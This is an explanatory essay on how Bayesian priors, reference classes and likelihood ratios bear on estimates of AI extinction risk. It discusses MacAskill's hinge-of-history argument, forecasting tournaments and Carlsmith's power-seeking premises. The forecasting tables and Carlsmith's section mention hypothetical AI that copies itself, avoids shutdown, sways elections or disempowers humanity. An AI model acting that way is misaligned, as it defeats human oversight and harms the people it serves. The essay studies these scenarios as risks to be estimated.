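After 10 cases the estimates differ by a factor of nine, and after 1,000 by a factor of two. When the record is short, the estimate mostly reflects what the person assumed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior and Laplace's rule both assume that the first threatening invention has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone believes that, and Freitas-Groff accepts that his estimate should perhaps be an upper limit, since it also ignores humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

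The number of cases also depends partly on how we choose to count them. When he counted broad categories of threatening invention, his fifty-year estimate was 5%, which by the formula corresponds to nine categories. When he counted inventions one by one, it was 0.61%, which corresponds to about 80. The same history thus gives estimates that differ by a factor of eight. Counting each invention separately is reasonable if each was a fresh test of whether technology can kill us all. But if the 80 inventions include ten slightly different explosives, the later ones added little evidence, just as repeating a medical test adds little.

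He also asked how high the true rate could be without making the record very surprising. If each category had a 40% chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 1% chance that all nine were harmless. For the longer list of individual inventions, a rate of 5.5% gives the same 1% chance. Nine safe categories therefore rule out near-certain extinction from each new one, but they don't show whether the rate is 3% or 3 in a million.

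### Averaging over classes

A person who can't decide between several classes might take an average, but the answer depends heavily on which kind. Suppose three classes give rates of 0.01%, 1% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is

(0.01% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.7%

and their geometric mean is

(0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.46%

The arithmetic mean is eight times as high because the 10% class supplies nine tenths of it. Changing the lowest rate from 0.01% to one in a billion would leave it at 3.7%, but would cut the geometric mean to 0.01%. A single rate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever the others were, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest figure. (He also averaged odds instead of probabilities, which would raise the 0.46% only to 0.48%.)

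The same choice accounts for his overall range of averages. For the same classes, his arithmetic mean for fifty years is 3.75% and his geometric mean is 0.032%. To reach a probability of 10%, someone starting from 3.75% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3, while someone starting from 0.032% needs a ratio of about 345. On Jeffreys's scale, a ratio of 3 is barely worth mentioning and a ratio of 345 is decisive.

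The arithmetic mean of the rates is correct if exactly one of the classes is right and we don't know which. If each has a one in three chance of being right, the probability of the event is a third of the sum of their rates. Ord and colleagues used the same formula for arguments that might be unsound. The geometric mean makes more sense if every class's rate is an inaccurate estimate of the same underlying rate, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

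For extinction from AI, the arithmetic mean seems to fit better, because people disagree about whether AI is more like an asteroid or the arrival of humans, and these aren't two noisy measurements of the same thing. But equal weights on the three rates would be strange for someone who had thought about it. With 98% on the lowest rate and 1% on each of the others, the mean is 0.12%. The weights matter at least as much as the averaging method. They come from arguments about how AI would work, so those arguments can't be counted again at full strength as evidence afterwards.

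### How to misuse a base rate

The maxim about extraordinary claims is easy to abuse when there are several reference classes to choose from. A sceptic can pick a class with a tiny rate and treat that rate as the known probability of extinction from AI. For example, he might pick the class of known threats, whose geometric mean in Freitas-Groff's survey is about 1 in 270,000. He would then demand evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 30,000 before accepting a probability of 10%.

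The false-positive ceiling then requires that at most 1 in 30,000 comparable false claims be as well argued. Hardly any argument about the future could meet that standard. The sceptic has in effect decided the question by choosing the class, although the arguments appear to have been tested and failed.

The arithmetic is correct, and so is the demand for strong evidence if the prior really is 1 in 270,000. The mistake is treating the rate as known. Suppose the sceptic is 90% sure that known threats are the right class, but allows a 10% chance that the right one is a class with a rate of 4%, about the average for threatening inventions. The prior is then

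0.9 × 0.00037% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%

and the evidence needed to reach 10% falls from 30,000 to about 28. Even with only a 1% chance that the other class is right, the prior would be 0.04%, and a ratio of about 280 would do.

This calculation works only when there is a specific alternative class and some reason to think the case belongs in it, as there is for AI. Someone who claims that dropping a pencil might destroy the world can't raise the prior by saying we might have the wrong class, because no class of similar events destroys worlds at a noticeable rate. Likewise, a critic who objects to a very low prior drawn from a huge class, such as everyone who will ever live, has to say which other class would be better and why.

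The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An alarmed person picks the megafauna as the reference class, treats their 50% extinction rate as the known probability that AI will kill us, and demands that anyone more hopeful produce evidence to match. To bring 50% down to 1%, the hopeful side would need evidence that favors AI being safe by 99 to 1. Such evidence is hard to supply for a machine nobody has built yet, so the alarmed person also wins the argument by choosing the class.

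Freitas-Groff found only one class, the megafauna, with an extinction rate in the middle or upper double digits. Other animals have fared better, with about 16% of mammal species on course to die out within a century, and no other species is known to have driven others extinct as humans did. He adds that the megafauna could still be the relevant case, because humans are the most intelligent species so far. That would justify giving the megafauna extra weight, but not ignoring every other class.

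Both sides can check a reference class by asking why its rate is high or low, and whether the same cause would operate in the new case. Large asteroids are rare because little rock is left in the solar system. Mammoths died out partly because they bred slowly and people hunted them. If the cause doesn't apply to the new case, even an accurately measured rate gives little reason to expect the same result.

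### Is any class good enough?

Critics of this way of arguing call it reference-class tennis, since each side keeps answering the other's class with its own. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. He also cites research showing that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it.

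The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They accept that the usefulness of reference classes is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is still good enough to set a premium. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice is much harder still for extinction from AI.

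They have looked at the usual candidates, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that we can't use any of these to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know. No theory of AI exists that is comparable to what we have for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do.

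They also argue that a forecaster's good record can't make up for the lack of a reference class. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast events across the full range of probabilities, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts for their scores under a common scoring rule to show that the first was better. We therefore can't use a good record on ordinary questions to decide whether to believe a forecaster who says 1% or one who says 1 in a million.

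Much of this is persuasive. An argument about AI with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the lowest of Freitas-Groff's priors, 1 in 10,000, to 0.2%, and the highest, 1 in 6, to 80%. Nobody can find the right prior in that range by counting past cases, and an estimate with a decimal place would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize governments that act on probabilities of unique events, which is a separate matter, and they don't object in principle to assigning them.

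But refusing to name a number doesn't remove the need for a prior. Anyone who finds an argument for extinction unconvincing has weighed it against some idea of how likely extinction was beforehand. Someone who grants that the argument has a likelihood ratio of 20 and still thinks the probability of extinction is below 1% must have started below about 1 in 2,000. They may never have thought of that figure, but their opinion makes sense only if they have a reason for a prior roughly that low.

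Narayanan and Kapoor also have views about how large the risk is. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put the limit for an optimist at around 1 in 7,000. They were commenting on the word "optimist" rather than making a forecast, but the comment relies on the kind of judgement that they say has no good basis. They also expect that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

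## Is it too improbable that we live at the most influential time in history?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues against the idea that events in our lifetimes will decide the whole future of humanity. He uses everyone who will ever live as the reference class, which is about as large as a reference class can be.

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill describes two views that would support this. On the Time of Perils view, people already have the technology to destroy themselves but lack the wisdom to control it, and the danger will fall if they survive the next few centuries. On the Value Lock-In view, someone will soon invent a technology that lets whoever is then in control lock in their values permanently. The usual candidate is AI more intelligent than any human, which might itself take control.

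### The argument from a random draw

MacAskill measures a person's influence by the good she could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He chose this definition because he wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so saving looks better unless today's opportunities are exceptional. He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of the astronomical number who will ever live.

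He bases the prior on the self-sampling assumption, a principle named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which each of us should reason as if we were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The prior probability of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million, and that of being among the million most influential people ever is a million divided by the number of people who will ever live.

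That total could be enormous. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even a billion people per century would add up to 10,000 trillion. If people also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, the total would be a trillion trillion, and the prior would be 1 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, the prior would still be 1 in 100 million.

Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, which gives a Bayes factor of about 3. The case for the Time of Perils or Value Lock-In consists of informal arguments that mostly don't rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms such as physical ones, and few outside critics have examined them closely. He finds it hard to see why these arguments should count for much more than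 the trial, let alone three million times as much.

(A footnote in the published chapter, as in the 2020 working paper, defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. Those are the posterior odds. The slip does no harm, because the figure of 10 million comes from the correct definition.)

The trial is an odd benchmark because it is weak evidence, and many everyday observations are far stronger. The false-positive rate is more useful. MacAskill had estimated it in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the decisive time. With that false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, which would raise a prior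 of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in a million.

He thought 1% was conservative, because the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars could all have seemed decisive. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". But some readers of the post doubted that it was common for people to see their own time as decisive. One pointed out that Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed rapid progress around them and explained it away by arguing that humanity was still young. Another suspected that most people before about 1500 saw history as stagnant or cyclical. Nobody in the discussion had measured how common the belief was, so the true rate could be well above or below 1%.

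### When the size of the future is uncertain

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's, which was about a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version includes a vast future population, so if we knew it was true, we would also know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would no longer be urgent. Mogensen suggests saying only that the expected future population is vast, where "expected" means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability.

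It is tempting to think that the prior is then 1 divided by the expected population. But let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If N is n, a random person has a 1/n chance of being in the top million. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

**P(we are in the top million) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)**

where E means the expected value. E(1/N) can be far larger than 1/E(N), because the small values of N dominate it.

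William Kiely had raised the same point in the discussion of the 2019 post, with an example that counts centuries instead of people. Suppose civilisation has a 10% chance of ending this century and will otherwise last exactly 1,000 centuries. Its expected length is about 900 centuries, so 1/E(N) is about 0.11%. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one remaining. The correct prior is therefore

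0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 10.09%

Mogensen applies the formula to people. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1 in a million trillion. Raising the probability from 1 in 77,000 to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of 76,999/9, or about 8,560. This is still very strong evidence, but the ratio is less than a thousandth of the 10 million MacAskill asked for.

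A sceptic needn't accept the 10%, because it is close to what the arguments about dangerous technology are supposed to establish. Anyone who puts it into the prior can't use those arguments again as evidence. A more neutral figure might come from humanity's record of survival. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction in the next one. The table shows how the result depends on the prior, counting only futures in which the current generation is the last.

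| Chance that this generation is the last | Prior of being in the top million | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,560 |
| 1% | 1 in 770,000 | about 86,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 15 million | about 1.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 7.7 billion | about 860 million |

The figure of 8,560 is somewhat circular, but the mathematical correction isn't. Even a one in a million chance that ours is the last generation makes the prior more than 100 million times as high as 1 in a million trillion.

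MacAskill accepted Kiely's arithmetic but replied that being the most influential person in a small population matters much less than being the most influential in a huge one. He corrected the post in March 2020. He wrote that the prior of 1/n applies if civilisation lasts n centuries, and that the claim at issue is both that we live at the most influential time and that we have an enormous future ahead. He argued that supporters of the two views are committed to this combined claim because they think it will probably be true if people act wisely this century.

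That is a good reply. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of a vast future secured by our generation gives the combined claim about 90%, and Mogensen's correction doesn't raise its prior. But Kiely answered that people can have influence even if the future turns out to be short. If humanity dies out because it failed a test it could have passed, the people who failed had enormous influence and didn't use it.

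Neither prior can be used as the starting probability of extinction. If humanity dies out this century, there will never be a trillion trillion people for us to be a random draw from. The 1 in 100 million figure was calculated on the assumption that extinction doesn't happen.

### Are early people more likely to be influential?

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, thought the argument depended mostly on the prior. He agreed that if the prior were as low as MacAskill said, the evidence probably couldn't overcome it. But he thought it was a mistake to pick an end date for history and spread the probability evenly up to that date. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so an early one rules out any later one. If the chance of such an event is the same in every century that begins without one having happened, it is more likely to happen in this century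 than in any particular later one.

Ord used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a decisive event. If 2,000 centuries have passed without one, the chance of one in the next century is 1 in 2,002. He preferred to count lives instead of centuries. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by this measure the next century is about a twentieth of human history so far, and the chance rises to about 5%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 2.5%. A likelihood ratio of 2.1 is enough to raise 5% to 10%, so even evidence as weak as that from the trial with a p-value of 0.05 would be enough.

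MacAskill replied that Ord was answering a different question. The chance that a decisive event happens this century isn't the chance that we are among the most influential people, because the event might be one that nobody can do anything about. He also thought that Laplace's rule fails for superlatives. It would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there are only ever three people, the chances don't even add up to 1:

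1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives in a population of known size, where somebody has to be the strongest person. But a decisive event such as extinction or lock-in may never happen, so the three people's chances of seeing one don't have to add up to one. The missing quarter is the chance that none of them does.

A reader raised a stronger objection by asking how likely Ord's prior made it that the decisive century was already in the past. Ord conceded that the probability was quite high. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event, which he said "reflects poorly on the prior". MacAskill added that such a long wait should make us favour priors on which the event is very rare. This makes the 5% hard to defend.

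MacAskill's even spread also fits the past badly. Another commenter pointed out that it would have given a tiny probability to people reaching the Moon within humanity's first million years, or to the modern world appearing within 10,000 years of the first farms. The commenter considered this extreme evidence for a less dogmatic prior. But someone else replied that a person using Ord's kind of prior would have expected these events much sooner, so the events don't give that prior much support.

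In the published chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He agrees that people at earlier times are more likely to be influential, but wants to treat this as evidence instead of building it into the prior. As with narrowing a reference class, the choice doesn't affect the result if we count each fact only once. The substantive disagreement is about how much the facts should change our estimate.

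### How much MacAskill already concedes

MacAskill thinks some facts about the present should greatly raise our estimate of the chance that we live at an unusually influential time. Civilisation still lives on one planet, so anyone's resources are an unusually large share of the total, and people can communicate almost instantly with nearly everyone else. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He argues that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, we should think there is at least a 10% chance that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years.

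Spreading that 10% evenly over a hundred centuries gives each one 0.1%. In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". The 2022 chapter leaves out the figures but still concludes that the claim is quite unlikely to be true.

Gregory Lewis, who had discussed the argument with him, saw a problem with these numbers. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. (The comparison is rough, because the prior was about people and the 0.1% is about a century.) The facts meant to supply this ratio themselves come with caveats and informal reasoning. Moving from 0.1% to 10% would take only another factor of 111. Lewis asked why further informal arguments, such as those about a particular danger, couldn't supply the rest.

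MacAskill replied that he had said openly that the fact that we are early, live on one planet and are growing so fast should produce an enormous update. He had, but this undermines his comparison with the trial. If informal reasoning can't justify an update of much more than a factor of 3, it can't justify his own update by a factor of 100,000.

Mogensen found a similar tension in MacAskill's belief that people today are more influential than those at any earlier time. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the random-draw assumption gives us at most a 1 in 100,000 prior chance of being among the million most influential of them. MacAskill accepts the claim anyway, mainly because people in 1600 knew little science and held moral views that we now reject. His argument is reasonable and shows that ordinary historical knowledge can overcome a very low prior.

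Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made two further objections. The first is that MacAskill can't be certain of his own model. If he gives it 80% credence, nearly all of his probability that we live at the hinge of history should come from the models that share the other 20%. If those models give an average probability of 1%, the total is at least 0.2%, even if MacAskill's model gives zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the same formula for flawed safety arguments, and here too the estimate that applies if the main argument is wrong affects the total far more than the argument's own tiny number. MacAskill had told Ord much the same thing, that given uncertainty about the prior, his own choice would be "washed out" by models that give weight to how early we are.

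Shlegeris's second objection is that even a modest risk makes this century extraordinary. The 2019 post supposed a 0.01% chance that civilisation survives for a trillion years, which is 10 billion centuries. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 0.1%. Civilisation could then face at most about 9,200 centuries as dangerous as this one, since

0.999^9,200 ≈ 0.0001

So at most about one century in a million can be this dangerous. Anyone who accepts both numbers already believes we live in a one-in-a-million century. Shlegeris didn't see why the evidence should be strong enough to support that belief but not a more improbable one. The only alternative is to put the risk this century far below 0.1%.

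MacAskill replied that evidence for an unusual position isn't automatically evidence for a still more unusual one. He is right about the logic, since a century among the 10,000 most dangerous needn't be the most dangerous, or the one in which people can do the most to reduce the danger. But the objection shows that if an argument from the length of the future worked, it would count against ordinary estimates of risk. Lewis gave the example of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. Before scientists had studied it, someone could have used MacAskill's argument to dismiss it as almost impossible, although the number of people who may live in the future has no bearing on how smoke affects the climate.

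### Which parts of the argument survive

The exact prior isn't justified. The table shows how several proposed priors change given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the most that MacAskill's false-positive rate of 1% allows. The rows differ so much partly because they concern slightly different claims.

| Assumption | Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Probability after a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
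| Random draw from a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million | about 1 in a million |
| 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,560 | about 0.13% |
| One 20-year period in the next 1,000 years | 1 in 50 | about 5.4 | about 67% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | about 2.1 | about 84% |

The third row comes from Ben Snodin's *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*. A donor only needs to compare the present with times she could pass her money on to, which may be within the next thousand years at most. If the best time to spend is one 20-year period in that span, the chance that we are in it is 1 in 50. Snodin thinks this is a reason to be sceptical, but not an overwhelming one.

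MacAskill accepts that this narrower comparison is the relevant one for donors, and his reply to it is stronger than his appeal to a low prior. People may live on one planet with a fast-growing economy for centuries, so these facts support the whole period without favouring our own lifetimes. They have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that now is a better time to spend than a hundred years from now. He also expects later people to be more influential because they will know more, as we know more than people did in 1600. Mogensen objects that the returns to investing may have risen along with the returns to spending, in which case the trend gives no reason to wait.

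MacAskill calls the claim fishy because he worries that the reasoning behind it is unreliable. This objection holds up best because it doesn't depend on an astronomically low prior. Events around us are easier to notice than those of the distant past or future. People who want more done about extinction, a group in which he includes himself, have a motive to believe that the risk is high. In the 2019 post he added that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology, citing trains and bicycles among other examples, though he called these anecdotes and wanted a proper investigation.

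With a prior of 1 in 100 million, the probability that we live at the most influential time stays close to zero almost regardless of how reliable the reasoning is. Reliability matters much more with a prior of 1 in 50. If only 1% of ordinary times would produce equally convincing arguments that they were decisive, the probability could be as high as 67%, but if 20% would, it could be no higher than about 9%.

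## How strong would the evidence have to be to change estimates of AI extinction?

In 2023, 22 people in one study estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation by 2100. Their first answers ranged from one in a billion to 65%. Nobody can check such estimates yet, but we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be to move from one to another. Moving from the lowest answer to the highest would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 billion. The participants also said in advance which events would change their minds.

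### The 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates come from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons with superforecasters, whose record of accuracy comes mostly from questions that resolve within two years. The 169 participants first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams and wrote out their reasons. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

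The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The experts' odds are about 8 times as high. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other.

The participants made these final estimates after hearing the arguments, so the estimates don't show why the groups disagreed. Both groups could have started from a prior of 0.1%, with the superforecasters giving the evidence a likelihood ratio of about 4 and the experts about 31. Or both could have given it a ratio of 10, with the superforecasters starting from a prior of about 0.04% and the experts from about 0.3%.

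The median expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and the median superforecaster at 0.074%. The experts' odds were about 7.5 times as high, nearly the same factor as for AI. Facts about AI can't explain the gap on nuclear war. The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the similar factors suggest that much of the disagreement was about how likely extinction is in general. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks.

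The choice of experts may have mattered too. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Wording can also greatly change such estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and different examples. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of nearly 800,000 to justify a change that large. An Institute employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to wording, which is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it.

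### Later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some were asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The two medians came from different people, but the mismatch suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion.

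The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover when advanced AI will arrive and how much it will matter, but not the chance of extinction. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. In nine months the superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase.

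In one of the tournament's surveys, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.2%, and at 1% if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. So even if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise only to 1%, unless they also changed their minds about what AGI would do.

### Which events would change the forecasters' minds?

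Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed the 22-person study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), to find the reasons for the disagreement. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

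Both groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition left out permanent loss of control. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. A sceptic who ended at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%.

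The participants' reasons show that the groups differed in both their priors and their readings of the evidence. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large animals, though one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often this had happened. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, that is, about how often such arguments support false conclusions.

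Participants also answered 37 questions about future events, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These answers show how strong they thought the evidence from each event would be. For example, a sceptic who would go from 0.1% to 1% is giving the event a likelihood ratio of about 10. The table starts from the groups' initial medians of 0.10% and 25%.

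| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' estimate if it happens | Implied ratio | Concerned group's estimate if it happens | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1.0% | 10 | 25% | 1 |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 1.3% | 13 | 17% | 0.6 |
| AI sways an election without anyone telling it to | 1.0% | 10 | 20% | 0.75 |
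| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 1.0% | 10 | 28% | 1.2 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 0.20% | 2 | 40% | 2 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 0.12% | 1.2 | 20% | 0.75 |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 0.10% | 1 | 6% | 0.19 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 0.10% | 1 | 2% | 0.06 |

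(The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The study also gives the sceptics' figure for the election as 1.5%, which would make the ratio 15.)

None of these events would bring the median sceptic's estimate close to the concerned group's, because going from 0.1% to 25% takes a ratio of 333. Two independent events, each with a ratio of 10, would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to about 9%, and three would raise it to 50%. But an AI that can avoid being shut down is also more likely to be able to sway an election, so the events are far from independent. The study didn't measure how people's estimates would change if several of them happened.

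Discovering that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would multiply the sceptics' odds by 10 and leave the concerned group's unchanged. The sceptics gave this finding a 1% chance and the concerned group a 25% chance, so it would surprise the sceptics much more. Some concerned participants also thought it would be a good sign if evaluators caught such abilities as early as 2030, because people would have time to respond. If no such finding appeared by the end of 2030, the concerned group's estimate would fall to about 23%, a ratio of 0.9.

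The concerned group would treat a theoretical solution to alignment as evidence of about 16 to 1 against catastrophe, while the sceptics would not count it as evidence either way. Many of the sceptics' doubts were about whether AI could kill everyone or would try to, and a theory of alignment does little to settle them for someone who doesn't trust theory.

Each group would also learn most if people it already agreed with changed their minds. This can be reasonable, since well-informed people usually change their minds for a reason. But a superforecaster who updates because other superforecasters did shouldn't then count their reason for updating as additional evidence.

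The ratios are rough. Participants answered the question about two disasters twice, first in about ten minutes and then in about an hour, with slightly more detailed rules the second time. The sceptics' ratio rose from about 3 to 13. The concerned group's ratio fell from 1.8 to 0.6, so the disasters would have raised their estimate of extinction risk according to their first answers but lowered it according to their second.

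A group's medians can also come from different people, so they may not be consistent with each other. The sceptics' median estimate was a 20% chance that forecasters would come to expect a technology capable of killing everyone. If that happened, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 0.75%. Someone who held both views would already have to put the risk at 0.15% or more, above the group's median of 0.10%.

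### A question that may already have an answer

The mathematics question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving one of several famous problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

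Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a controversial solution. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* noted that independent mathematicians still had to examine the proof. Under the study's rules, a panel must also agree that the key pieces came from an AI system.

If the proof holds up, it is a remarkable achievement, but it is almost no evidence about extinction, judging by the forecasters' own estimates. In 2023 the median sceptic gave such a result a 20% chance and the median concerned participant a 10% chance. Given that result, the sceptics' median estimate of extinction risk would have risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's would have fallen slightly. Even an unlikely result is weak evidence about extinction if it is about as likely whether or not AI will one day kill everyone.

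They might answer differently now that they have seen it happen. But anyone who says the proof greatly raises the risk of extinction should explain why an AI that is good at mathematics is much more likely in a world that ends in catastrophe than in one that doesn't.

### The disagreement shrinks over longer periods

The two groups in the study disagree partly about timing. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

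| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned group | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% | about 47 |
| A broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | about 1.6 |

The broader set of outcomes in the last row includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore mostly reflects doubt that AI could kill nearly everyone within about 75 years, not a belief that AI is safe. The evidence most likely to raise their estimate would show that AI can do great harm quickly, or that killing the last survivors in remote places is easier than it seems.

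### Carlsmith's premises and the base rates

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used an argument about mechanism, rather than past cases, to estimate the risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents that plan strategically | 65% |
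| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, roughly doubling the odds. Small changes in the premises are enough to produce that increase. Six premises at 60% each give 4.7%, and six at 70% each give 11.8%.

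Carlsmith's 5% is his judgement after considering the evidence, so it isn't a prior. Freitas-Groff averaged reference classes to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, also by 2070, and got about 0.03% or 4%, depending on the averaging method. The grid shows how evidence of different strengths changes these two priors and an intermediate one of 0.4%.

| Prior | After a ratio of 1.8 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 | Ratio needed to reach 5% |
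|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 175 |
| 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 29% | 13 |
| 4% | 7% | 29% | 81% | 1.3 |

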